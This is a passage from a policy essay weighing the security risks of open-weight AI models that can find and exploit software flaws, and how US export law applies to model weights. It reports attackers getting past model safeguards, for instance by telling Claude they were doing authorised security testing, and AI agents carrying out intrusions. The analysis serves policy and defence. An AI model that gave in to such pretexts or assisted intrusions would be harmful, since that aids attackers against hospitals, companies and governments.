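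Provos has a good way to filter out the false alarms, which is to require the model to trigger the fault before anyone sees the report. Triggering a fault takes some offensive skill, which is one reason defenders need it. Models can also help write and test patches. A company that scans its code before shipping avoids the problem of getting users to install patches, because no user has the flawed version yet.

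Old software is harder to secure. After finding new flaws in OpenNDS, a program behind the login pages of many Wi-Fi networks, Forescout concluded that organisations can no longer assume they will have months to coordinate a repair, and called for much faster patching. That is sensible, but a hospital may have to test an update with its medical equipment first, and may be unwilling to risk skipping that test even with a language model's help. In the meantime, the patch itself may help an attacker, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed.

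Speed also helps attackers by letting them make many attempts. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face breach failed, but the models could keep trying until something worked. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's conclusion that attacks at this speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

### Full disclosure and Metasploit

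Security researchers argued about whether to publish software flaws long before language models existed. Supporters of "full disclosure" published the details of a flaw, sometimes with a working exploit, because they thought secrecy let vendors ignore it while criminals used it. Critics replied that publication let many more criminals exploit the flaw. Many researchers now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and publish later.

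A similar dispute began in 2003 over Metasploit, a free collection of exploits and supporting tools. It makes attacks much easier to carry out, but companies also use it to test their own networks. Provos places open models in the same tradition as Metasploit and AFL, a "fuzzer" that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. He argues that in each case the security profession decided to give defenders the tool.

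| What someone publishes | What an attacker gets | How defenders can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Details of one flaw | A way to attack that flaw | Patch it or work around it |
| Metasploit | Ready-made exploits, mostly for known flaws | Patch the flaws in the collection |
| AFL | New crashes, which a person must turn into exploits | Run it first and fix the crashes |
| A cyber-capable open model | New flaws and sometimes new exploits | Run it first, and again whenever the code changes |

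The case for publishing attack tools like Metasploit partly applies to open-weight models, because defenders need to see their systems as an attacker would and secrecy mostly hinders people who obey rules. But Metasploit mostly contains old exploits, so a defender can install the matching patches and be safe from nearly all of them. A model can create new exploits, including for software that hasn't been written yet.

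Full disclosure of a software flaw gave the vendor something specific to fix and embarrassed it publicly if it did nothing. Publishing GLM-5.2 did not show vendors what code to fix. The fuzzer AFL is a closer parallel because it finds new flaws, but turning its crashes into exploits took scarce human skill, some of which the best open models now supply.

History is also weaker evidence than Provos suggests. Security professionals came to accept tools like Metasploit, and many surely had good reasons, but nobody can compare the damage with what would have happened if Metasploit had stayed private. Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher holds back a flaw until it is patched, may be the more useful precedent. Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights so that selected partners could test the model first. But two weeks is far too short to repair everything a model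 might find, whereas a researcher holding back one flaw is waiting for only one patch.

### Do open models help defenders most?

One reason open release may help defenders more than attackers is that a defender who can fix a flaw only needs to find it, while an attacker usually also needs an exploit. Open models have been better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8, but its 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench was well below Mythos 5's 78.

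That advantage is shrinking quickly. GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench two months earlier. Z.ai trained the new model to find flaws, but it also became better at exploiting them than the company intended. After the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models near the frontier would speed up the threat. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the scores partly support his warning.

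Defenders also differ in what they gain. A bank with access to Mythos 5 already has a stronger tool, so GLM-5.3 mainly offers it privacy and lower costs. A company outside the approved lists gains much more, but so does a criminal whom closed models refuse to help. Nobody has measured both gains on a common scale, so the claim that defenders benefit most is unproven. The defenders most likely to benefit are software companies with the staff to scan their code before each release and fix the flaws they find. A small clinic that installs updates twice a year gains little directly, and until it installs them, it is exposed to anyone who can use a downloadable model to work out from the patches which flaws they fix.

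## What do attackers gain from an open release?

An open release gives attackers a copy of the model that nobody can take back and that they can use without a provider monitoring them. Criminals with little skill probably gain the most. The attacks documented in 2026 are limited evidence of how much open release helps attackers, because many of the attackers used closed models and in other cases the model is unknown. So far AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which is enough to do serious harm.

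### Which models have attackers used?

One of the best-documented cases is a spying campaign from October 2026, which the security company CrowdStrike attributes to a group it calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China. The group used ARTEX, a program that divides an attack among several AI agents (models that choose actions and carry them out with software tools). Over 11 days, it used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries.

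Counts of the group's victims differ widely. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, which is best read as a minimum. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives about 140 compromised targets, which is best read as an estimate because it includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

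The group mainly used DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its weights, but it may not have run the model privately. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which suggests the group may have been using DeepSeek's paid service. If so, the company could have cut off the group's access, and publishing the weights may have contributed nothing to the campaign.

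CrowdStrike earlier investigated four hacking groups active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that they mostly used Anthropic's closed Claude models, along with open-weight DeepSeek models. All four got past the models' safeguards. A separate attacker used Claude agents and ARTEX against South Korean banks, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

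*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The NCSC says attackers are combining ready-made attack programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models on other people's servers. The agency doesn't name any models or estimate how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers.

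Google's evidence also doesn't show what share of the models attackers use are open. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous teams of agents. It covers misuse of Gemini, Google's closed model, and of tools from outside Google. Data Governance Signal highlights the attackers' use of stolen credentials for language models, which suggests some were using other people's accounts.

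Lopez Conte (2026) examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious groups outside governments, and argues that policy has not kept up. The study, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, comes from UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute. It warns about a trend, which is a different kind of evidence from records recovered from an attacker's server.

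| Case or report | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| VAPOR PANDA (CrowdStrike) | DeepSeek identified, perhaps through its paid service | Second commercial model unknown |
| Four hacking groups (CrowdStrike) | DeepSeek identified | Claude identified, and used more |
| South Korean banks | Unknown | Claude identified |
| Rise in attacks since September (NCSC) | Open models in general, none named | Resold access, no model named |
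| November report (Google) | Unknown | Gemini identified |
| Non-state groups (UNIDIR) | Open-source AI in general, specific model unknown | Unknown |

The table can't show which kind of model attackers use more, because the sample is biased. CrowdStrike learned so much about the four groups because they had all left their servers open to anyone on the internet. VAPOR PANDA's controller also occasionally exposed its records. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a well-secured private machine would leave no records with a provider, and investigators might never learn which model they used. Private use of open weights is therefore probably more common than the documented cases suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

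### Copies that nobody can recall

Opponents of release are right that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out and that malicious users can run it offline. The International AI Safety Report warns of both, as summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI safety report flags escalating threats*.

Bot Mutiny reports that ARTEX's Chinese developers first published it as open source, then made it proprietary after attackers had used it. The change did not end the misuse, since VAPOR PANDA was still able to use ARTEX in October. The group may have obtained it in some way other than keeping an old public copy.

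A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait, because it can still publish a harmless model after a month's delay but can't recall a dangerous one after release. Users of the harmless model would lose a month. The argument for waiting is strongest when the developer expects to learn something during that month, for instance from outside testers. It is weaker when nobody plans further testing, since the delay also leaves defenders without a tool they may need.

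Attackers can keep their copy of an open model permanently, but the danger it poses may not last. Defenders can run the same model and fix the flaws it finds, so a model from 2026 may be much less useful against well-maintained software in 2028. Old machines that nobody updates will remain exposed, however. Attackers can also retrain their copy or write better software to direct it, so the danger could grow for some time after the release.

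### Attackers whom no provider can ban

A company that runs a closed model can look for signs of an attack and close the attacker's account. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several AI-driven campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machine doesn't need an account, so the developer can't cut off their access this way.

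Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin goes further in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, warning that such an attacker can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". He is right about the provider but overstates the case for defenders, because the victim can still observe what the intruder does on its network. According to Martin, the NCSC finds current attack programs noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier.

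The comparison with closed models also depends on how well providers enforce their rules. The four groups in CrowdStrike's investigation ran long campaigns mostly on Claude, often after telling the model that they were doing authorised security testing. Monitoring did not prevent those attacks, but it can make attacks more expensive and less reliable, since a banned attacker has to get another account and may lose access during an intrusion.

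Small-time criminals cannot afford the hardware to run GLM-5.2 and would probably rent the model from a host, which could ban them. But they might instead steal computing capacity from a cloud customer. In one intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker broke into a victim's cloud account, turned on its AI services and asked for more graphics chips. With enough capacity, an attacker could run an open-weight model at the victim's expense until the victim or the cloud company noticed.

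Open weights have also changed what criminals can sell to each other. In late 2025, Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial services, whose providers could cut off its access. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers can now build such tools themselves by downloading GLM-5.2. A seller could also offer criminals a model that doesn't depend on a commercial service.

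### Cheaper skill and more attacks

Opponents of release also argue that it gives advanced skills to people who could not otherwise attack anyone effectively. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google about AI in general. CrowdStrike's study of four groups gives the argument some support, since two of them showed less technical skill than the others but still compromised several targets. However, the four groups mostly used Claude, so this is better evidence that AI helps weak attackers than that open weights do.

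CyberInsider reports that a financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. It is not known which model the agents used.

In June, a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs then in circulation weren't very good. He thought most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI for much larger operations. Attack programs such as ARTEX have since supplied some of that skill by organising the agents for the attacker. Some of the danger attributed to open models therefore comes from combining them with a good attack program.

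Nearly all the attacks the NCSC has described used familiar methods. The agency says "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the usual precautions would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It says AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. An old password that a company forgot to remove might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can check for such mistakes at thousands of companies.

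If an account from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure is right, attackers are already beginning to use AI for more than finding old mistakes. The institute, which reports flaws to the owners of affected systems, said that an AI agent using ARTEX attacked its network in September. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays the claim second-hand, the attack used two zero-days and took 12 minutes to go from initial access to full control. The model is unknown, and a person rather than the AI might have supplied the two zero-days.

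Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human intruder typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. The damage need not rise in proportion, however. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face breach failed, for example. People also still set the pace of some attacks. Zorz describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, investigated by the security company Kaspersky, in which people broke in by hand and then waited two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the main administrator accounts.

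The cost of computing is unlikely to limit attackers much. In one of VAPOR PANDA's intrusions, the agents that planned the attack processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. At the rate AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, the planning would cost about $640, far less than a spy agency would pay for access to a foreign ministry's email. DeepSeek's models are usually cheaper.

Attacks are increasing, but it is difficult to say how much of the increase comes from open releases. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in the first 30 days of October. The company sells protection against such attacks, and better detection could explain part of the increase. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. The increase that the NCSC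 later reported began after a summer of strong open-weight releases, but ARTEX was spreading at about the same time. No published study separates the two causes.

Attackers may keep this advantage for a while. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose AI issues a mistaken command may lose one of 200 targets, but a similar mistake by a defender's AI could shut down the defender's own hospital or bank.

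### How to work out the marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what would happen with existing tools and models. This use of the term comes from a 2024 framework by Kapoor and co-authors for judging the risks of open models. The framework's six steps could be used to assess, for example, whether GLM-5.2 helps a small-time criminal attack companies that have not installed a recent patch.

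1. **Describe the threat.** The criminal wants money, has limited skill and does not care which company pays. A vague threat such as "AI hacking" would be impossible to assess.
2. **Estimate the risk without the release.** The criminal could use Metasploit, buy a stolen account on a closed model or download an older open-weight model.
3. **Consider the existing defences.** Many companies have antivirus software and automatic updates, and providers ban some of the people who abuse closed models.
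4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and people on Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get past its safeguards. Neither fact shows how many extra companies lost money.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** They can install patches faster and scan their own code with GLM-5.2, but a small company may have nobody to do either.
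6. **State the assumptions.** The answer depends on how long a stolen account lasts, for instance, and on whether another developer would soon publish a similar model.

If criminals would break into 100 companies without GLM-5.2 and 110 with it, the model's marginal risk is the ten extra break-ins. Criminals' existing tools explain the other 100, so opponents of release exaggerate if they blame the model for all 110, and supporters can't cite those tools to explain the extra ten.

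Attackers in the 2026 cases already had good alternatives before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed. They used jailbroken Claude models, resold access and older open-weight models. These alternatives lower the marginal risk of each new release but don't eliminate it, because a stolen account may stop working, a jailbroken model may refuse the next request, and an older open-weight model may fail where a newer one succeeds.

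Marginal risk can also change without any change to the model. If Anthropic and OpenAI became much better at detecting criminals, stolen accounts would be less useful, and attackers would gain more from an open-weight model of the same quality. Better safeguards on closed models would still reduce total harm, but they would weaken the argument that an open release adds little because criminals can already use Claude.

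Kapoor and co-authors concluded in 2024 that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. Tests of skill are much better now, but the missing evidence is mostly about attackers' behaviour, such as what criminals do when a provider bans them. Some may switch to an open-weight model within an hour, while others may give up or go back to simpler fraud.

### How small risks add up

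Wallace and colleagues object to judging each release only against the last, because small increases can compound. Suppose that each new open-weight model increases successful attacks by 10 per cent. The first raises the total from 100 to 110, and its developer can reasonably call this a small change. The next is judged against 110 and adds 11. After seven releases the total is about 195, nearly twice the original, although no developer added more than 10 per cent.

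The comparison hides the increase because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Developers could correct for this by also comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. They would then have one figure for what the latest release adds and another for how far the danger has risen since that date.

Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. Suppose Z.ai and Moonshot publish equally capable models on the same day. Each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, because attackers would have had a comparable model anyway. But if neither had published, attackers would have had nothing comparable, so the two releases together did increase what attackers could do.

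A developer may still be right that holding back its own model would achieve little. This is a good argument for releasing the model if rivals are about to publish something similar, but a weak one if they are months behind or might also agree to wait. In either case, it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. That total need not keep rising, because defences also change between releases. If companies prevented more attacks each year than new models added, the number of successful attacks would fall, though it would fall further without the releases.

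### What a delay is worth

This example uses assumed numbers, not measurements from a real attack. A flaw affects 100,000 machines, and the maintainers publish a patch on day 0. Each day, owners install it on 5 per cent of the machines that still lack it. After *t* days, 100,000 × 0.95^*t* machines remain unpatched.

If attackers have a working exploit on day 2, they can choose from 90,250 unpatched machines. If they need until day 30, about 21,500 remain, because owners have patched almost 69,000 in the intervening 28 days. Attackers wouldn't necessarily break into every unpatched machine. If they compromised the remaining machines at the same rate as owners patched them, they would get into about half, or roughly 45,000 with the early start and 10,700 with the late one.

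The result depends heavily on the patching rate.

| Share of unpatched machines patched each day | Unpatched on day 2 | Unpatched on day 30 | Machines protected by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98,010 | 73,970 | 24,040 |
| 5% | 90,250 | 21,464 | 68,786 |
| 10% | 81,000 | 4,239 | 76,761 |
| 50% | 25,000 | Almost none | About 25,000 |

A delay helps most when owners patch at a moderate pace. If they hardly patch at all, most machines are still exposed on day 30. If they patch half of the remaining machines every day, three-quarters are safe before even the fast attackers begin. A delay doesn't protect machines that nobody will ever update, unless someone disconnects them.

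An open-weight model could work out a flaw from its patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and bring exploitation forward from day 30 to day 2. The full 28 days count as marginal risk only if no other attacker would have had an exploit before day 30. If a well-equipped group was already attacking on day 2, the release mainly adds attackers.

Holding back a model has a similar effect on every flaw that people patch in the meantime. If one flaw like this appeared each month, a six-month delay would give owners the chance to patch six flaws before these attackers arrived. But attackers would again exploit the seventh flaw, after the release, on day 2. The delay has a lasting benefit only if owners use it to become faster at patching. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC urged organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet.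 The timing of the next model's release matters much less to organisations that manage this.

### Criminals and states

The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, but the two gain different things from an open-weight model. A large state can train its own experts, buy unknown flaws and save them for important targets. It doesn't need instructions from a public model to attack a company, and its own staff can exploit a new flaw within days.

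States still want AI's help with cyberattacks. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that in May Google saw groups linked to China and North Korea taking a strong interest in using AI to find flaws and develop exploits. VAPOR PANDA seems to have gained mainly in scale, since it attacked more targets than before. It combined AI with resources that an ordinary criminal may not have. For example, a human operator gave the agents internal data from 2022, which they used to break into a Greek government body.

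The open release of a Chinese model probably matters least to China, because its agencies could presumably get access to a model from DeepSeek or Z.ai even if the developer kept the weights private. North Korea has fewer AI companies, and foreign providers have strong reasons to refuse it an account. A free download with no regional limits is worth more to a government in that position, provided it can get the hardware to run the model.

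Criminals start with less skill than spies, so the same model can add more to what they can do. They also have more use for a model that succeeds only against weak networks. A spy usually needs to get into one particular ministry, but a ransom gang can try a thousand small businesses and skip those it can't break into. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on a poorly defended simulated network, which would disappoint a spy, but a gang could make money with a much lower success rate.

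The criminals who gain most from an open release may be those with enough money and knowledge to run the model privately but without the skill to write their own exploits. A rich gang can buy or rent private servers, but it may already employ skilled people. A beginner with a few hundred dollars would probably depend on a hosting company.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. For states, that mostly means spying on more targets at once. Criminals could also launch attacks that previously required experts. In the example of the 100,000 machines, a capable state might already be attacking a few chosen victims on day 2. An open release could allow many criminal groups to start on the same day, and they would attack any unpatched machine they could find.

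## Can export controls reach a model whose weights are public?

US export law gives the government very little power over model weights that anyone can download, because the Commerce Department generally cannot require a licence for software that its owner has published without restriction. The government has real power over weights that a company keeps private. In June 2026, for example, the department ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence, although lawyers doubt that the order was valid. The government can also make later models harder to build, mainly by limiting sales of chips.

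### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), they cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American parts, software or technology. A chip shipped from California to Malaysia therefore stays under American rules when someone resells it to China.

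Most covered items need no licence for most destinations. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number, and an ordinary program that is not on the list can go almost anywhere without a licence.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule exists because an engineer who learns how to make a controlled part can take that knowledge home. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners.

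Suppose a Canadian on a temporary visa works for an AI company in San Francisco. If a colleague shows her controlled source code, that counts as an export to Canada. Letting her copy a controlled model's weights probably does too. The law is much less clear on whether it is an export when she asks the finished model a question and reads the answer.

### A licence requirement by letter

BIS normally adds items to its list through a public rule. An "is informed" letter, such as the one Anthropic received, is faster because it is private and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security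 calls unprecedented.

That breadth fits poorly with the regulation he cited, which, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reports from a copy of the letter that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that such users would get hold of the models. But "unacceptable risk" is the regulation's test, and Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence purpose the models would serve. A worldwide ban might make sense if Chinese or Russian agents could easily pose as customers elsewhere, but he would still have needed to explain why a hospital in Norway required a licence.

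He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had followed that law's consultation and public-notice process, and whether open-weight models with a similar capability remained in unrestricted use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). By then, GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two days.

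### Is using a hosted model an export?

The answer depends on what the government was trying to control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possible targets: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can produce, and any use of the model.

Export law applies most naturally to the weights, which he regards as the technology itself. Someone might object that the deemed-export rule does not cover weights, because it exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read, and weights are at least as hard to read. The rule does cover technology and source code. Nobody has given this objection much weight, and a control on weights would have had little effect on Anthropic's customers, because the weights of Fable 5 never left its servers. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, some of whom Anthropic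 might have needed to repair the safeguards.

An export control on a model's answers would affect its customers. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If Fable 5 helped a foreign customer build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might therefore be an export, while a soup recipe would not be. This theory could justify blocking certain answers, but Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter named two entire models without specifying any kind of answer.

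To defend what it did, Commerce has to argue that any use of the model is an export. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question sees neither its weights nor its code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, though this is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify existing ones.

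The government's better reply is based on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Someone who asks Fable 5 enough questions can pass part of its ability to a new model, so access may eventually transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the object code as a deemed export. The comparison is fair, although distillation may be easier than reconstructing a large program.

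Loveless puts the government's case more generally in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. They have, but the exporter normally has to hand something over. A hosted model gives users across the border "access to capability rather than possession of technology", as Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

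Commerce's theory would also make many of Anthropic's customers exporters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that foreign employees may reach a controlled model indirectly. For example, a German programmer in Texas might use a coding tool that sends some requests to Fable 5 without her knowledge, and her employer would have to detect and stop this.

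A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to settle the question. The department had not conceded the point, and its 26 June letter partly relaxing the order still referred to "deemed exports" of Mythos 5.

### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes most public software from the rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a guide for researchers, lists unrestricted public websites, books, libraries and open conferences as ways to do this. A model on Hugging Face under the MIT licence closely fits this description.

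The rules give companies an odd incentive to publish a model's weights, even though publication can't be reversed. Suppose an American company has trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. If it sells access, Commerce can at least try to require a licence. If it wants to send the private weights to one laboratory in France, Commerce has a clearer basis for requiring one. But if it posts the weights for everyone, including people in Moscow and Pyongyang, the model generally falls outside the rules.

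The exclusion also depends on the public being free to redistribute copies, so a licence with no regional limits supports a developer's claim to it. An American developer that cautiously forbade redistribution in certain countries, as Tencent does for its image model, would have a weaker claim than one that imposed no conditions.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might itself have used the exclusion, on the ground that Fable 5 was widely available. This seems unconvincing, because although anyone could pay to use Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic and its hosts could obtain or share a copy of the model.

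The exclusion also applies to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 is a foreign product, but the EAR would otherwise cover copies on American servers because they are in the United States. Since the files are published, the EAR don't restrict Hugging Face from exporting them.

Commerce could change this, since the exclusion is a regulation and already has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, as do certain files for 3D-printing guns, even when someone has posted them online. A similar exception for the weights of cyber-capable models could stop an American developer from publishing them or an American website from hosting them.

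It would be much less effective against Z.ai, which could post the files on a Chinese site. Just Security makes two further objections to export controls on open models. Developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse at home, because a US gang that uses a US model to attack a US hospital doesn't export anything.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

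The Biden administration tried to write a general rule for weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule put certain closed weights on the control list for the first time, under the number 4E091. The rule broadly exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* describes. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest published model, so a large enough open release would have lifted the controls on some closed models.

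The control's threshold was 10^26 training operations, but the amount of computing used in training was a poor guide to which models could hack. GLM-5.2 was probably far below the threshold, so the control would probably not have applied even if the model had been closed and American. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights in use at each step times the number of tokens in the training text. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion tokens for the original GLM-5, which uses 40 billion weights at a time. That gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7 per cent of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the later training of GLM-5.2 would have to be many times larger than the original training.

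Accounts of the rule's end differ. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. Just Security says only that Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Reddie, writing in June 2026, calls the 4E091 requirement "currently not enforced", which implies that it had not been repealed. Most likely, Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, and left the formal repeal for later. Either way, Commerce had no working general rule on weights when it wanted to restrict Fable 5, and it used a letter to one company instead.

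### Encryption and the right to publish code

Any rule against publishing weights would face a free-speech objection that programmers first used successfully in the 1990s. At the time, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to post its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found the licensing system an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

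These cases settled less than people often claim. In Bernstein's case, the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In Junger's case, the court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

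The compromise left some strange distinctions. The 2016 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules exempts a printed book of encryption source code but still covers the same code on a disk. Developers could remove published encryption code from the controls by meeting certain conditions, such as notifying the government.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program because training produces them automatically, and people can't read ideas in them the way they can in source code written by a person. In that respect they are closer to the program that unlocked DVDs. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a licensing office could favour some developers over others. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include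 First Amendment protections.

In other cases about licences to publish, courts have looked for clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A private letter forbidding an American company to release its weights, with no published criteria, would do badly on all three. Z.ai, as a Chinese company acting abroad, has no comparable constitutional rights, but Americans who want to download its models might. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad.

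### The rules on intrusion software

Export rules already cover some hacking tools. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that BIS has controlled encryption tools and dual-use software for decades. The closest precedent for cyber-capable models dates from 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict systems that create or operate "intrusion software". They were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

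BIS proposed an American version in 2015, and security researchers protested. They said the draft might require Americans to get a licence before reporting a flaw to a foreign software company or sending attack code to a colleague abroad during a breach. BIS dropped the draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries added exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The American rules that took effect in 2022 also allow most exports of these tools without an individual licence, but restrict sales to certain governments.

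These rules control software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. GLM-5.2 can write exploits, but Z.ai built it as a general-purpose model, so it would probably fall outside this definition even if its weights were private. A private model that a company had fine-tuned only to write exploits would be much more likely to meet it. If the company published that model, the exclusion would apply, as it does to the free version of Metasploit.

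The exceptions would also be hard to copy in a rule on weights. An official can exempt a researcher who sends an exploit to a vendor for repair because the recipient and purpose are known. Publishing a model makes it available to researchers and criminals at once, with no stated purpose for an exemption to depend on.

### What reaches a developer in China?

The United States added Z.ai to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. The list restricts what others may send to a company, so an American supplier needs a licence to provide Z.ai with covered chips or private technical data. It does not prohibit Z.ai from giving away its own products or Americans from downloading them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 seventeen months after it was added to the list.

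Controls on advanced chips do more to hinder training, which takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, than to stop people from running a model that already exists. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the smaller version of GLM-5.2. Chip controls may make a cluster of ten thousand chips expensive to assemble even if some smuggling continues, but they would have to be nearly perfect to keep eight chips from a criminal group.

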